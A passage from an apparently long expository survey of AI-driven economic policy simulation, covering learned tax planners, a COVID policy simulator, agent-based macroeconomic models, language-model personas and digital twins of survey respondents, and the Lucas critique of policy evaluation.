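The learned schedule looks strange. The US rates rise with income, while the Saez rates fall in this economy because of how its incomes are spread. With four workers, the learned rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules. Without one, a finance minister would have serious trouble defending such a schedule in parliament.

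The AI Economist's planner could not see workers' skills. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that tries to infer workers' hidden traits from their behavior. In the same four-worker economy, it reached about the same productivity as a planner trained with the AI Economist's learning method, with higher equality. Unlike the Stratego program Ataraxos, which had a record of the true answers to learn from, this planner had no record of the workers' true traits.

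### Workers learn to game the tax

High earners found a way to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. This works when marginal rates fall as income rises. Suppose a worker earns 200 coins over two years. The table shows the total tax under two made-up schedules whose rate changes at 100 coins a year:

| Schedule | Earn 100 each year | Earn 200, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% up to 100 coins, 10% above | 100 | 60 |
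| 10% up to 100 coins, 50% above | 20 | 60 |

Bunching income saves 40 coins when tax rates fall as income rises, and costs 40 coins when they increase with income. The researchers saw no bunching under the US schedule, where rates rise throughout.

Nobody programmed this trick into the workers, and it reduced the learned planner's revenue. The planner still raised more revenue than the other schedules, and its welfare scores already include the loss. But workers could only use tricks that the simulator allowed, and it did not let them hide income.

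### Why the formula worked best with the wrong elasticity

The Saez formula requires an elasticity, which Zheng and colleagues first estimated much as an economist would. They trained workers under a range of flat taxes and used regression to measure how total income changed with the share that workers kept. This gave an elasticity of about 0.87. They then tried many other values in the formula and found that welfare was highest at about 3. In the top-bracket example above, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and 3 gives 12%.

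The researchers attribute much of this gap to trade between workers. In the four-worker economy, only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate went up, the builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though their own tax rates had not changed.

The formula counts the builder's lost income but not the gatherers'. The gatherers' loss matters a lot because both planner scores penalize outcomes that hurt the poorest. Entering a higher elasticity lowers the formula's rates, which partly makes up for the omission. The regression could not reveal the problem because under a flat tax everyone's rate rises together.

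Zheng and colleagues used the best-performing elasticity in their comparisons, so the planner outperformed the best-tuned version of the Saez formula. A real finance ministry could not tune the formula this way and would have to estimate the elasticity with something like the regression.

### A different schedule for every map

The researchers trained planners on six versions of the economy with each of the two scores, making 12 settings. They measured the distance between two tax schedules by squaring the difference in each rate, adding the squares and taking the square root. The median distance was 0.15 between training runs in the same setting and 0.57 between runs in different settings. Spread evenly over seven brackets, these distances are differences of about 6 and 22 percentage points per rate.

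The result was similar within each setting, so it doesn't depend much on luck in training, but it does depend on the details of the economy. On some maps, water separates an area with both wood and stone from an area with only stone. When the two most skilled builders lived in the richer area, the planner that maximized equality times productivity taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at a lower rate than incomes below 84. When those builders lived in the poorer area, it taxed them at a higher rate.

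Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the method adapts well. But it also means a government couldn't adopt a learned schedule without knowing which simulated economy its country resembles.

The choice of score even changed which of the older approaches scored higher. The Saez formula always beat the US rates on income-weighted utility, but the US rates often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Rawat concludes that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that people can respond only through the actions in the model.

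The researchers warn that their conclusions "are not meant to be applied in the real world". They chose settings that roughly reproduced the 2018 US income distribution under US taxes, but little else in the simulation comes from real data. The simulated economy has at most ten workers, who make no systematic mistakes once trained and earn all their income from wood, stone and houses.

### A pandemic version fitted to US data

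Some of the same researchers then used real data to build a simulator of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, described in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021). The agents were the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each choosing how strict its restrictions would be. The planner was the federal government, which set direct payments of up to $55 per person per day. Stricter rules reduced infections but increased unemployment, and federal payments made it easier for states to afford strict rules.

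The researchers calibrated the simulator by adjusting its parameters until its output matched real data up to November 2020, then checked the results against data from December. Given the real governments' decisions, the simulator roughly reproduced actual deaths and unemployment through April 2021.

Each government's score was a weighted average of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index:

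F = αH + (1 − α)E

For each government, the researchers chose the α that made its actual record score highest, which favored the real decisions. The learned policies still scored 4.7% higher at the federal level and did better in 33 of the 51 state-level governments. They imposed stricter rules early and relaxed them sooner, which led to fewer deaths and higher average unemployment. Federal payments came to $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality.

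That saving depended heavily on α. When the researchers had the federal government give health four times as much weight relative to the economy, the learned policy spent an average of $4.4 trillion.

Unlike the tax planner, these agents used a simple formula whose weights people can inspect. The weights showed that the states tended to relax restrictions as infections fell, but also simply because time had passed. A state that followed the same rule in a longer pandemic would relax restrictions at the wrong time.

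The advantage over real policies held under most changes to how strongly infections and unemployment responded to restrictions. These checks did not change the simulator's assumptions of a single variant of the virus, no reinfection, and complete immunity after vaccination. The Delta variant violated those assumptions in the summer of 2021, around the time the paper appeared.

### Learning agents in macroeconomic models

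Macroeconomists already use models in which households and firms plan ahead. These models become very hard to solve when households differ from one another, so many researchers now use reinforcement learning.

In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Curry, Trott and colleagues trained 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government that taxes and redistributes. When every agent learned independently, training often failed, as it can with the AI Economist. Training the different types of agent in stages worked, and the government achieved higher welfare than fixed tax rules did. However, the same economy could settle into several quite different stable patterns, so a planner could find a good policy for one while the real economy was in another.

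Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, checked the approach against known answers. In their system, MARL-BC, households decide how much of their wealth to spend and, in most versions, how much to work. In the simplest textbook model, households do best by spending a fraction 1 − αβ of their wealth, where α is the importance of capital in production and β is how much households value the future. This fraction is about 66% when α is 0.36 and β is 0.95, and a learning household found it after roughly 10,000 steps.

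With 20 households, MARL-BC also reproduced the main features of a well-known model of inequality, though wealth was somewhat more equal, with a Gini index of 0.18 instead of 0.25. The researchers then made some households earn better returns on their savings than others. The Gini index rose to 0.61 in the most extreme version, and households that earned nothing on their savings learned to spend almost everything they had. Economists often have to write that behaviour into their models by hand. The largest version had 529 households and took about two hours to train on an ordinary processor. A follow-up, *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), is meant to cut such training to seconds.

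More sophisticated learning does not always help. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compared nine learning methods for setting interest rates in a simple model fitted to US data. The best was one of the oldest, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It also did better than the Taylor rule, a standard interest-rate formula, although its results varied widely.

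### Taxpayers played by a language model

Karten and colleagues' LLM Economist replaces the trained networks with large language models (LLMs). Each of the 100 simulated workers is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, given a written description of a person. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who thinks that high taxes punish success, and another is a teacher who believes the wealthy should pay more. The researchers draw the workers' skills from US census data. Each worker chooses its weekly hours, from 0 to 100, and its income is its skill times those hours.

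The planner is another copy of the model. It sees past results and can change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points at a time. The workers and the planner learn only from records of earlier choices and outcomes in their prompts, while their weights stay fixed.

In one version, workers also lose a fixed amount of utility when their description implies that they would be unhappy with the tax system. This makes them more varied than the AI Economist's workers, but the planner is then partly optimizing for the preferences a language model attributes to an entrepreneur or a teacher.

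In that version, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher on social welfare than the US federal rates. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve on Saez solutions too, but in their results a schedule they call perturbed Saez scored 114% above the US rates. A Saez schedule also beat the planner's in a simpler version with three tax brackets. Both Saez schedules started from the language model's answer and improved on it, so the language model did much of the searching. The sizes of these gains depend on how the researchers chose to measure utility, so they can't be compared with the AI Economist's 8% or 12%.

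When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, it reached only 62% of the best possible welfare, because workers had not finished adjusting before the next change. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90%. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, raised this to 98%.

The researchers also let workers vote each year on who would set the taxes. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year, and welfare changed suddenly or gradually depending on who won.

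In another simulation, *TaxAgent* (2025), a language-model planner did better than three other tax systems, including a Saez schedule. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, describes such simulations as useful for generating and testing ideas alongside existing methods, but warns that the simulated workers may reflect the language model's biases more than the behaviour of real people.

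### Testing taxes in a model fitted to households

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, tried to make the workers more realistic by training simulated households to imitate choices recorded in survey data. MuZero could learn the rules of Go from its own games, but the researchers found that learning how a whole economy works from data alone is still too hard, because few datasets record how households, firms and markets respond to the same event. They therefore took their model's structure from economic theory and calibrated its parameters to national statistics.

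The simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. One-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. The model was worse at predicting changes in working hours and sudden turning points, such as the start of the pandemic in 2020, and these are what a government would most want to know about before a large tax change.

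The researchers then asked a language model to choose tax policies for 2025. When it could first test policies in the economic model, simulated GDP was 8.9% higher than when it chose without testing, and 10.3% higher in a scenario with an epidemic. For a rich country, that is several years of normal growth from a change in taxes alone. A difference this large may mean that the untested choices were very poor, or that the economic model greatly exaggerates what taxes can do.

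## Simulated populations: agent-based models and language-model respondents

The advice of a planner that learns tax policy in a simulator can only be as good as its simulated taxpayers. In the AI Economist, simulated workers learned their behaviour by trial and error, and their scores counted only coins and effort. Researchers who want more lifelike people have mostly either written rules of thumb for many agents and let them interact, or had a language model answer questions as a particular person would.

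### An economy built from individuals

An *agent-based model* simulates many individual agents whose actions and interactions produce large-scale results. The economist Thomas Schelling built a famous early one to explain racial segregation in American cities. Agents of two races live on a grid, and an agent moves if too few of its neighbours share its race. Sharply divided districts can form without any rule requiring them, even when every agent would be content in a mixed district.

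*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) describes such models in terms of each agent's fixed attributes, its variables, which change over time, and parameters that apply to the whole model. In Schelling's model, the attribute is an agent's race, the variable is its position, and the parameter is the share of similar neighbours below which agents move. The computer calculates each period from the previous one. Central banks' standard models, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, instead usually assume that households and firms plan ahead as well as possible, and solve equations for the prices at which supply equals demand. In an agent-based model, a shop can run out of stock, and a worker can miss a job vacancy.

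*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a full-scale model of Austria, with one agent for each person and each business. The version for the end of 2010 has 4,729,215 people in the workforce and 4,130,385 outside it. Census and business records supply the totals, such as the number of firms in each of 62 industries. The people in the model are a *synthetic population*, an invented set of people whose totals match the real ones. Other modellers fill in the details of such populations from household surveys.

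The agents then need rules. Workers earn the average wage of their industry, and people who lose their jobs receive about 36% of their former wage. Households spend about 94% of their income on goods and services. A firm needs fixed amounts of labour, machinery and materials for each unit it makes. The researchers read these amounts off Austria's input-output tables, which record how much every industry buys from every other. To decide how much to produce and what to charge, firms forecast output and inflation with a simple formula. For output, measured on a logarithmic scale, it is:

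expected output next quarter = α × output this quarter + β

The agents re-estimate α and β as new figures come in. They learn from their mistakes without ever understanding how the economy works.

The agents meet in markets every quarter. Firms look for loans and workers, produce what they can, and sell it. Customers arrive in random order and are more likely to visit firms that are large or have low prices. Customers who find nothing left to buy keep their money. A bankruptcy can spread losses through these markets. The firm's workers have less to spend, its suppliers lose orders, and its bank has to write off the loan and may lend less to others. The researchers run the model 500 times with different random draws and average the results to get a forecast.

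### Two settings that fit the same past

Poledna and colleagues took most of their parameters directly from official statistics. Often no record exists, so modellers calibrate the parameters instead, as was done for the pandemic simulator. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe calibration in four steps. The modeller picks parameter values to try, summarises the output in a few statistics (such as the average and variability of unemployment), adds up how far these are from the real figures, and keeps the values that come closest.

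Calibration finds parameter values that make a model match the data, but these may not be the true values. The choice of summary statistics largely determines what a modeller can learn. For example, total unemployment can't be used to estimate a parameter that affects only which people lose their jobs. Better search methods don't remove this problem, and a comparison across 41 models found no clearly best method.

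Suppose that the town with the flat tax cuts its rate from 50% to 40% over ten years. It does this gradually, so that the share residents keep rises by the same 1.8% each year. Total income rises by 44% over the decade. The town's modeller wants to know how much of this came from the tax cuts and how much would have happened anyway. Two very different answers fit perfectly:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
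|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 2 | 0.5 |
| Growth that would have happened anyway | None | 2.8% a year |
| Income after ten years (100 at the start) | 144 | 144 |
| Effect on revenue of returning to a 50% tax | −13% | +14% |

The share that residents keep grew by a factor of 1.2. In setting A, this change accounts for the whole rise in income, a factor of 1.2² = 1.44. In setting B, it accounts for a factor of only 1.2^0.5 ≈ 1.10, and ordinary growth provides the rest. Both settings give the same income in every year of the decade, so no summary statistic based on income can distinguish them.

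Now the council considers going back to 50%, which would raise the rate by a quarter and cut the share of income that residents keep by a sixth. Income would fall by 31% in setting A, so the town would collect less tax, but by only 9% in setting B, so it would collect more. If the town kept cutting taxes at the same pace, both settings would give the same forecasts, so you couldn't tell from a good forecasting record which is right either. A sudden change in the rate would help, because income would respond much more strongly in A than in B.

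Models with hundreds of parameters can have many more such pairs that go undetected. Critics of agent-based models have long argued that so many parameters let a modeller match any pattern in the data. Poledna and colleagues accept that this is a serious weakness of earlier models, so they tune theirs as little as possible and test it on quarters they did not use to fit it.

### How well the models forecast

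For that test, Poledna and colleagues set up the Austrian model at 39 different starting points between 2010 and 2019 and forecast up to 12 quarters ahead from each. They compared the model's errors with those of a DSGE model and several purely statistical models. The agent-based model did about as well as the others on the main measures, including output and inflation. They describe it as the first agent-based model to compete with standard models in this way. This is a respectable result for a model that simulates nearly nine million people, but it also means that the extra detail brought no clear gain in accuracy for the economy as a whole. The model's advantage is that it also forecasts each industry.

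*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the comparison. It covers 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the original model, thanks to more realistic rules and systematic calibration. However, every model forecast investment poorly for Austria from 2015 to 2018.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) models Austria using the same kind of input-output tables and fixed production recipes as Poledna and colleagues' model, but almost nothing else from it. It leaves out the learned expectations and the detailed data on individual agents, and needs roughly 183,000 times less simulation. Its output forecasts are still competitive, and the paper concludes that most of the accuracy comes from the tables. If so, a good forecast is weak evidence that a model's rules for people's behaviour are right, and those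 rules matter most when a government changes a tax.

The UK's lockdown of March 2020 gave forecasters a rare chance to test their models on a policy that nobody had tried before. On 21 May 2020, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere published a forecast that output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England forecast a fall of 30%.

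The model is simpler than a full agent-based one, with a single household and one firm for each of 55 industries. It moves forward one day at a time, and firms use up their inventories when suppliers close. The researchers had to decide which inputs each industry can do without. Standard formulas gave implausible results, such as a steel mill almost stopping when restaurants close because steel companies buy canteen meals, or a mill replacing iron with meals. The researchers instead had industry analysts rate whether each input was essential for two months of production, and let firms in the model keep producing without the non-essential ones.

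*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) later examined how much of this success was luck. The original forecast had missed by about 14 percentage points for the average industry, so its overall accuracy came partly from errors that cancelled out. It did especially badly on car making and air travel. Different mixes of assumptions also gave good results. As with the town, this makes it hard to tell which assumptions are right, since harsher closures with flexible production could produce about the same recession as milder closures with rigid production.

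People's reactions were mostly an input to the model. The team relied on a 2006 US government study of a hypothetical pandemic to estimate how far consumers would cut back to avoid infection. That study predicted that spending on health care would rise, but it actually fell. The forecast is therefore good evidence that the model captured how a shutdown spreads from one industry to the next, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can predict behaviour.

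### What central banks do with them

Central banks use agent-based models mostly to study shocks that spread through a network. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 24 central banks. Payment systems were among the first topics, and financial stability became the main one after the crisis of 2007–09. In a typical model, one bank fails, its lenders take losses, and some of them fail too. Others sell assets to raise cash, which lowers prices and causes losses for everyone who holds the same assets. Versions of this model cover British banks, investment funds and insurers, and the banking systems of Mexico, Peru and Colombia.

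Researchers also use such models to compare possible regulations. A study at Austria's central bank simulated markets where investors trade with borrowed money. A ban on short selling (betting that a price will fall) made prices steadier but extreme crashes more likely. A tax on transactions made crashes rarer but prices more volatile. Only a compulsory limit on risk made prices steadier and also made trading easier. Bank of England researchers found that automatic pauses in trading reduce the size and frequency of flash crashes, in which a price collapses and quickly recovers.

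Agent-based models suit finance because supervisors can often see who owes what to whom, and contracts determine much of what happens after a default, whereas a household's response to a tax is not set by contract. Borsos and colleagues, who work at five central banks, describe the models as a complement to other tools. Adoption has been slow. Bank of England staff first used one in 2008 and did not follow it up until 2016.

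Models of entire economies have had less influence. EURACE, one of the most ambitious, simulated an economy with several regions. The European Commission funded it, and groups in Bielefeld and Genoa developed it further. Poledna and colleagues list the weaknesses that kept EURACE and its rivals from wider use, and say every model had at least one. Many described a hypothetical economy, which a finance ministry cannot use to estimate what a higher sales tax would raise next year. These models had an arbitrary number of agents, and a time step might not correspond to a month or a quarter. Developers usually tested whether a model reproduced general patterns, such as booms and busts or a few very large firms among many small ones, but plenty of wrong models can do that.

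### Asking a language model instead

An agent-based modeller has to write rules for everything the agents do, and for an untried policy there may be no data to base those rules on. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they think and do, so it can produce an answer to a question about any policy. The simplest way to use it is a *prompted persona*, in which the researcher describes a person, such as a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican, and has the model answer a survey as that person.

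Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared personas with agents built from long interviews. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, played games for real money, and took part in five experiments. They repeated the survey, games and experiments two weeks later, because people's answers and choices can change.

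For each participant, a language model received either basic demographic facts, the interview, or more, and predicted the person's answers. The researchers removed survey questions that largely repeated the interview. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the shares of survey answers it predicted correctly were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
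| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Persona from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas were barely better than giving everyone the same answer. The interviews added nine points, and a random fifth of each transcript was enough for most of that gain. A statistical method without a language model reached 72.6%, but it had to learn from other people's answers to the question it was predicting, and no such answers exist for a new policy.

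The study's first version became known for finding that its agents were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. That is less impressive than it seems, because in the latest results, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale.

The interviews did not help to predict behaviour in the money games, where players decide, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the interview, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players also chose the highest-earning option more consistently than the real ones did. These games are probably the closest thing in the study to a decision about taxes. Simulated taxpayers with the same flaw would take savings that many real people overlook or would feel bad about taking.

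### Digital twins of real people

Companies now sell *digital twins*, language-model copies of specific people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the person and the twin the same new questions. The 19 new studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

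Accuracy depended on how far the twin's answer was from the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by a sixth of the scale and scored 0.833. On average, the twins scored 0.748. Personas with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. So adding hundreds of answers about someone's personality, finances and reasoning barely improved accuracy over demographic facts alone.

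The twins also captured differences between people only weakly. Across questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's averaged 0.20, about the same as between height and intelligence. Demographic personas reached 0.145, so the extra information did help here, but only slightly.

These results look worse than those of Park and colleagues, probably in large part because the questions differed. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from other attitudes and from conversations about the same broad themes. They suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because the two are so similar. Peng and colleagues' questions were much further from the information in the twins.

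Memorization may also matter, because the General Social Survey has been public for decades and language models may have seen its results, or reports of well-known experiments, during training. Peng and colleagues raise this concern about earlier tests and used new materials in their own. Neither study measures the effect of memorization. But a model can't have memorized the effects of an untried policy, so the tests with new materials are the better guide for policy.

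### Averages, differences and effects

A government setting a tax usually needs to predict average behavior, so errors about individuals matter less if they cancel out. Peng and colleagues found that they often don't. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers calculate that the twins' average was about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. Adding more twins would hardly help, because the error comes from the language model they all share.

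The simulated answers are also too uniform. In Park and colleagues' survey, answers from demographic personas had only 70% of the spread of real ones, and giving the model full interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. The personas' attitudes also matched their politics too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and being liberal or conservative was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 among demographic personas, and 0.38 with the interviews and surveys. In a town made of such personas, conservatives would oppose the new tax too consistently, and too few residents would react in unusual ways, even though such residents can strongly affect how much a tax raises, especially if they are rich.

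Language models do much better at predicting which treatments have large effects. The average treatment effect in an experiment is the average difference between a group that receives a treatment, such as reading a story about deliberate harm, and a group that does not. Across Park and colleagues' five experiments, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92 for agents with interviews and survey answers, though five experiments are too few to tell how well this holds in general. These agents predicted the sizes of the effects far less well, typically exaggerating them by a factor of 4.9, while demographic personas exaggerated them by a factor of 8.2. In the one experiment where people showed almost no effect, the demographic personas produced a clear effect, and agents with only survey answers produced one in the opposite direction.

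This would be a problem for the town, whose best tax rate depends on the size of residents' response. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.25 and a simulation produces an estimate of 1.25, five times the true value. The formula 1/(1 + e) then gives a rate of 44% instead of 80%, and the town collects 28% less than it would at the correct rate. A simulation with this flaw could still help the town choose which of several letters to taxpayers to try first, since that needs only the ranking.

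### Training on psychology experiments

A third method changes the language model itself. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. In many of these experiments, people repeatedly choose between options with uncertain rewards. The new model, Centaur, reads a description of the experiment and a person's choices so far, and predicts their next choice.

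The score for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. On people left out of the training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur also did better than Llama and the psychological model when one experiment's story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets.

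Critics wondered whether Centaur was using the task descriptions. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can exploit such habits without understanding the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four experiments by deleting the instructions or replacing them with an instruction to always choose option J. If Centaur relied on the descriptions, it should have become much worse at predicting people's choices, especially in the second case. It did get worse, but still beat the specialized models on all four experiments. When Liu and Ding left only the list of past choices, it still beat them on two.

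Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data. When they kept the format of an experiment but hid what people saw and what rewards they got, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain the models' performance, though Liu and Ding's result suggests that the instructions may matter little.

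Oh and Gobet's comparison of old and new experiments matters more for policy. On the original 160 experiments, model size made little difference, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on people it had not seen. On 18 experiments outside the training data, larger models were clearly better. Only three of the 14 specially trained models beat the best model without special training, which all 14 had beaten on the original experiments. A model trained on records of behaviour is therefore much less dependable in new situations than in familiar ones. A new tax is a new situation, and none of these experiments resembles filing a tax return.

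### Groups of people in 2026

Newer studies often aim to predict groups instead of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys, such as whether older people support something more than younger people do, 84.3% of the time. A statistical model based on demographics was right 76.8% of the time, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were right about 83% and 81% of the time.

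On questions left out of its training, the small model put about 4.5% of answers in the wrong category, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model. On entirely new questions, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the Claude models. These are good results for opinions and a much better basis for planning a survey than a set of individual twins, but they don't show what people would do after a policy changed.

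*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) simulates consumer confidence over time. It uses real survey respondents as personas, gives the language model the news from a particular date, and weights the answers as the survey does. The researchers compare the results with the official index of consumer confidence. Because the index keeps changing, they can test a simulation against it every month and see whether it fails. A government should want a simulation that can be tested this way.

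Simulations are getting much larger. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadians with different skills would judge their country's AI strategy, lists several earlier projects, including one on a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 language-model agents. A large population is useful for studying how opinions or money move between people. It also makes the results look smooth and precise, but it doesn't reduce the errors that agents share because they rely on the same language model.

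### Towns of AI agents

In some simulations, language-model agents live together over time instead of answering questions one by one. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes Smallville, a virtual town with 25 agents. Each agent remembered past events, drew conclusions from them, and planned its days. Over two simulated days, the agents passed on news, made friends and organized a party. The number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out of 300 possible pairs. When the researchers questioned the agents about whom they knew, only 6 of 453 answers were made up.

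The researchers did not compare Smallville with a town of 25 real strangers, who probably would not have got to know most of their neighbours in two days. So these figures describe how agents with a particular language model and kind of memory behave together. The same goes for the elections in the LLM Economist, where two simulated workers kept voting for each other. Real voters may well do the same, but the simulation can't show that, and a different language model might behave differently.

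Such towns are more direct evidence about AI agents than about people. If people start letting AI agents negotiate, shop or apply for jobs for them, markets will contain real language-model agents, and a simulation that uses the same models will resemble those markets much more closely than any simulated town resembles a human one.

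## Fixed rules: what happens when people respond to a policy

Researchers mostly judge simulated populations by how well they reproduce what people already do. But a government considering a new tax needs to know what people will do once the tax has changed their situation. Developers of game-playing programs rarely face this problem, because no player can change how a bishop moves in chess, and OpenAI could retrain its Dota 2 program whenever the publisher changed the game.

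The rules of a society are less fixed. One reason is that people change their behaviour in response to a policy. In 1968 the US government added a temporary 10% surcharge to income tax to slow spending, but spending fell less than the government had hoped. The economist Robert Lucas explains in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people who know a tax will soon end keep spending much as before, so the share of their take-home pay that they spend rises immediately. A model that treats this share as constant predicts too large a fall in spending.

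People also invent moves. British employers pay a payroll tax called National Insurance, and in the 1980s and 1990s some firms avoided it by paying bonuses in gold bars. When the government closed that route, tax advisers found others, such as paying in fine wine.

Finally, people change the rules themselves. François Hollande won the French presidency in 2012 after promising a 75% tax on income above €1 million. That December, the Constitutional Council struck down the tax because it applied to individuals, whereas French income tax applies to households. The government replaced it with a levy on employers, which lasted two years.

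A simulator can in principle reproduce changes in behaviour if its workers can learn, but it can't produce a bonus paid in gold bars unless somebody has programmed gold bars. A planner that can only set tax rates can't prepare for a court ruling that forbids one of them.

### The Lucas critique

Changed behaviour has been studied the longest, and Lucas's paper is the standard reference. Lucas mainly criticized the use of the *Phillips curve*, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Large forecasting models in the 1960s and 1970s included this relationship, and simulations with them implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

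Lucas's argument against this has three steps:

1. **The equations in a forecasting model describe people's decisions.** The Phillips curve looks like a law connecting two national totals, but it comes from firms deciding how much to produce and workers deciding what wage to accept.
2. **Good decisions depend on what people expect.** A bakery that sees the price of bread rise will bake more if it thinks bread has become more valuable compared with other goods. It has no reason to do so if all prices and wages are rising equally.
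3. **What people expect depends on policy.** If the government lets inflation run at 4% every year, firms and workers will come to expect 4%.

So a change in policy changes the equations, including the ones that the government used to choose the policy.

Lucas works this out in a model where each firm sees the price of its own product but can't tell at once how much of a rise is general inflation. In simplified form, the result is:

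output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5, inflation has averaged 2%, and everyone expects it to stay there. In a year when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above trend, and in a year when it is zero, output is 1% below. A statistician would correctly find that each extra point of inflation comes with half a point of extra output. The government then raises inflation to 4% and keeps it there. Output rises by 1% at first, but once people expect 4% inflation, output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%.

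Even the value of s can change, because it depends on how much of an unexpected price rise a firm attributes to demand for its own product. When general prices and relative prices have equal variance, the firm attributes half of the rise to that demand. If policy triples the variance of general prices, the share falls to a quarter. A government that keeps trying to surprise people therefore gets a smaller increase in output from each surprise.

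Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating the equations often and correcting for recent errors, which works for the next few quarters while policy stays roughly the same. But a good forecasting record doesn't show what a new policy would do, just as the town's income records didn't, since they fitted two different elasticities.

The errors could be large. In 1962 the US introduced a tax credit for firms that bought equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected it to be permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to disappear has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. His model was simple and may exaggerate how quickly firms can adjust.

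In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, the economics bloggers arpitrage and Imas give the usual account of the 1970s, in which expansionary policy brought high inflation together with high unemployment, partly because workers who expected inflation demanded higher wages. But oil prices also jumped that decade, and a jump in oil prices can raise both inflation and unemployment even if expectations don't change. The 1970s therefore show that the Phillips curve was unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about how much of the failure came from people adapting to policy.

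Lucas thought economists could still predict how people would respond to a policy if it followed a clear rule that people understood. He wrote that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". This is a problem for a tax schedule like the AI Economist's, because taxpayers can't easily predict rates that even its developers couldn't explain.

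### A town that measures at the wrong rate

The town with the flat tax can make a similar mistake without anyone forming expectations. Its formula for the best rate, 1/(1 + e), assumed that the elasticity e was the same at every tax rate. Suppose that income is really

1 − t²

where t is the tax rate. Residents hardly react to low taxes and react strongly to high ones. The council doesn't know this formula. It can only measure how income responds near the current rate, which gives an elasticity of 2t/(1 + t).

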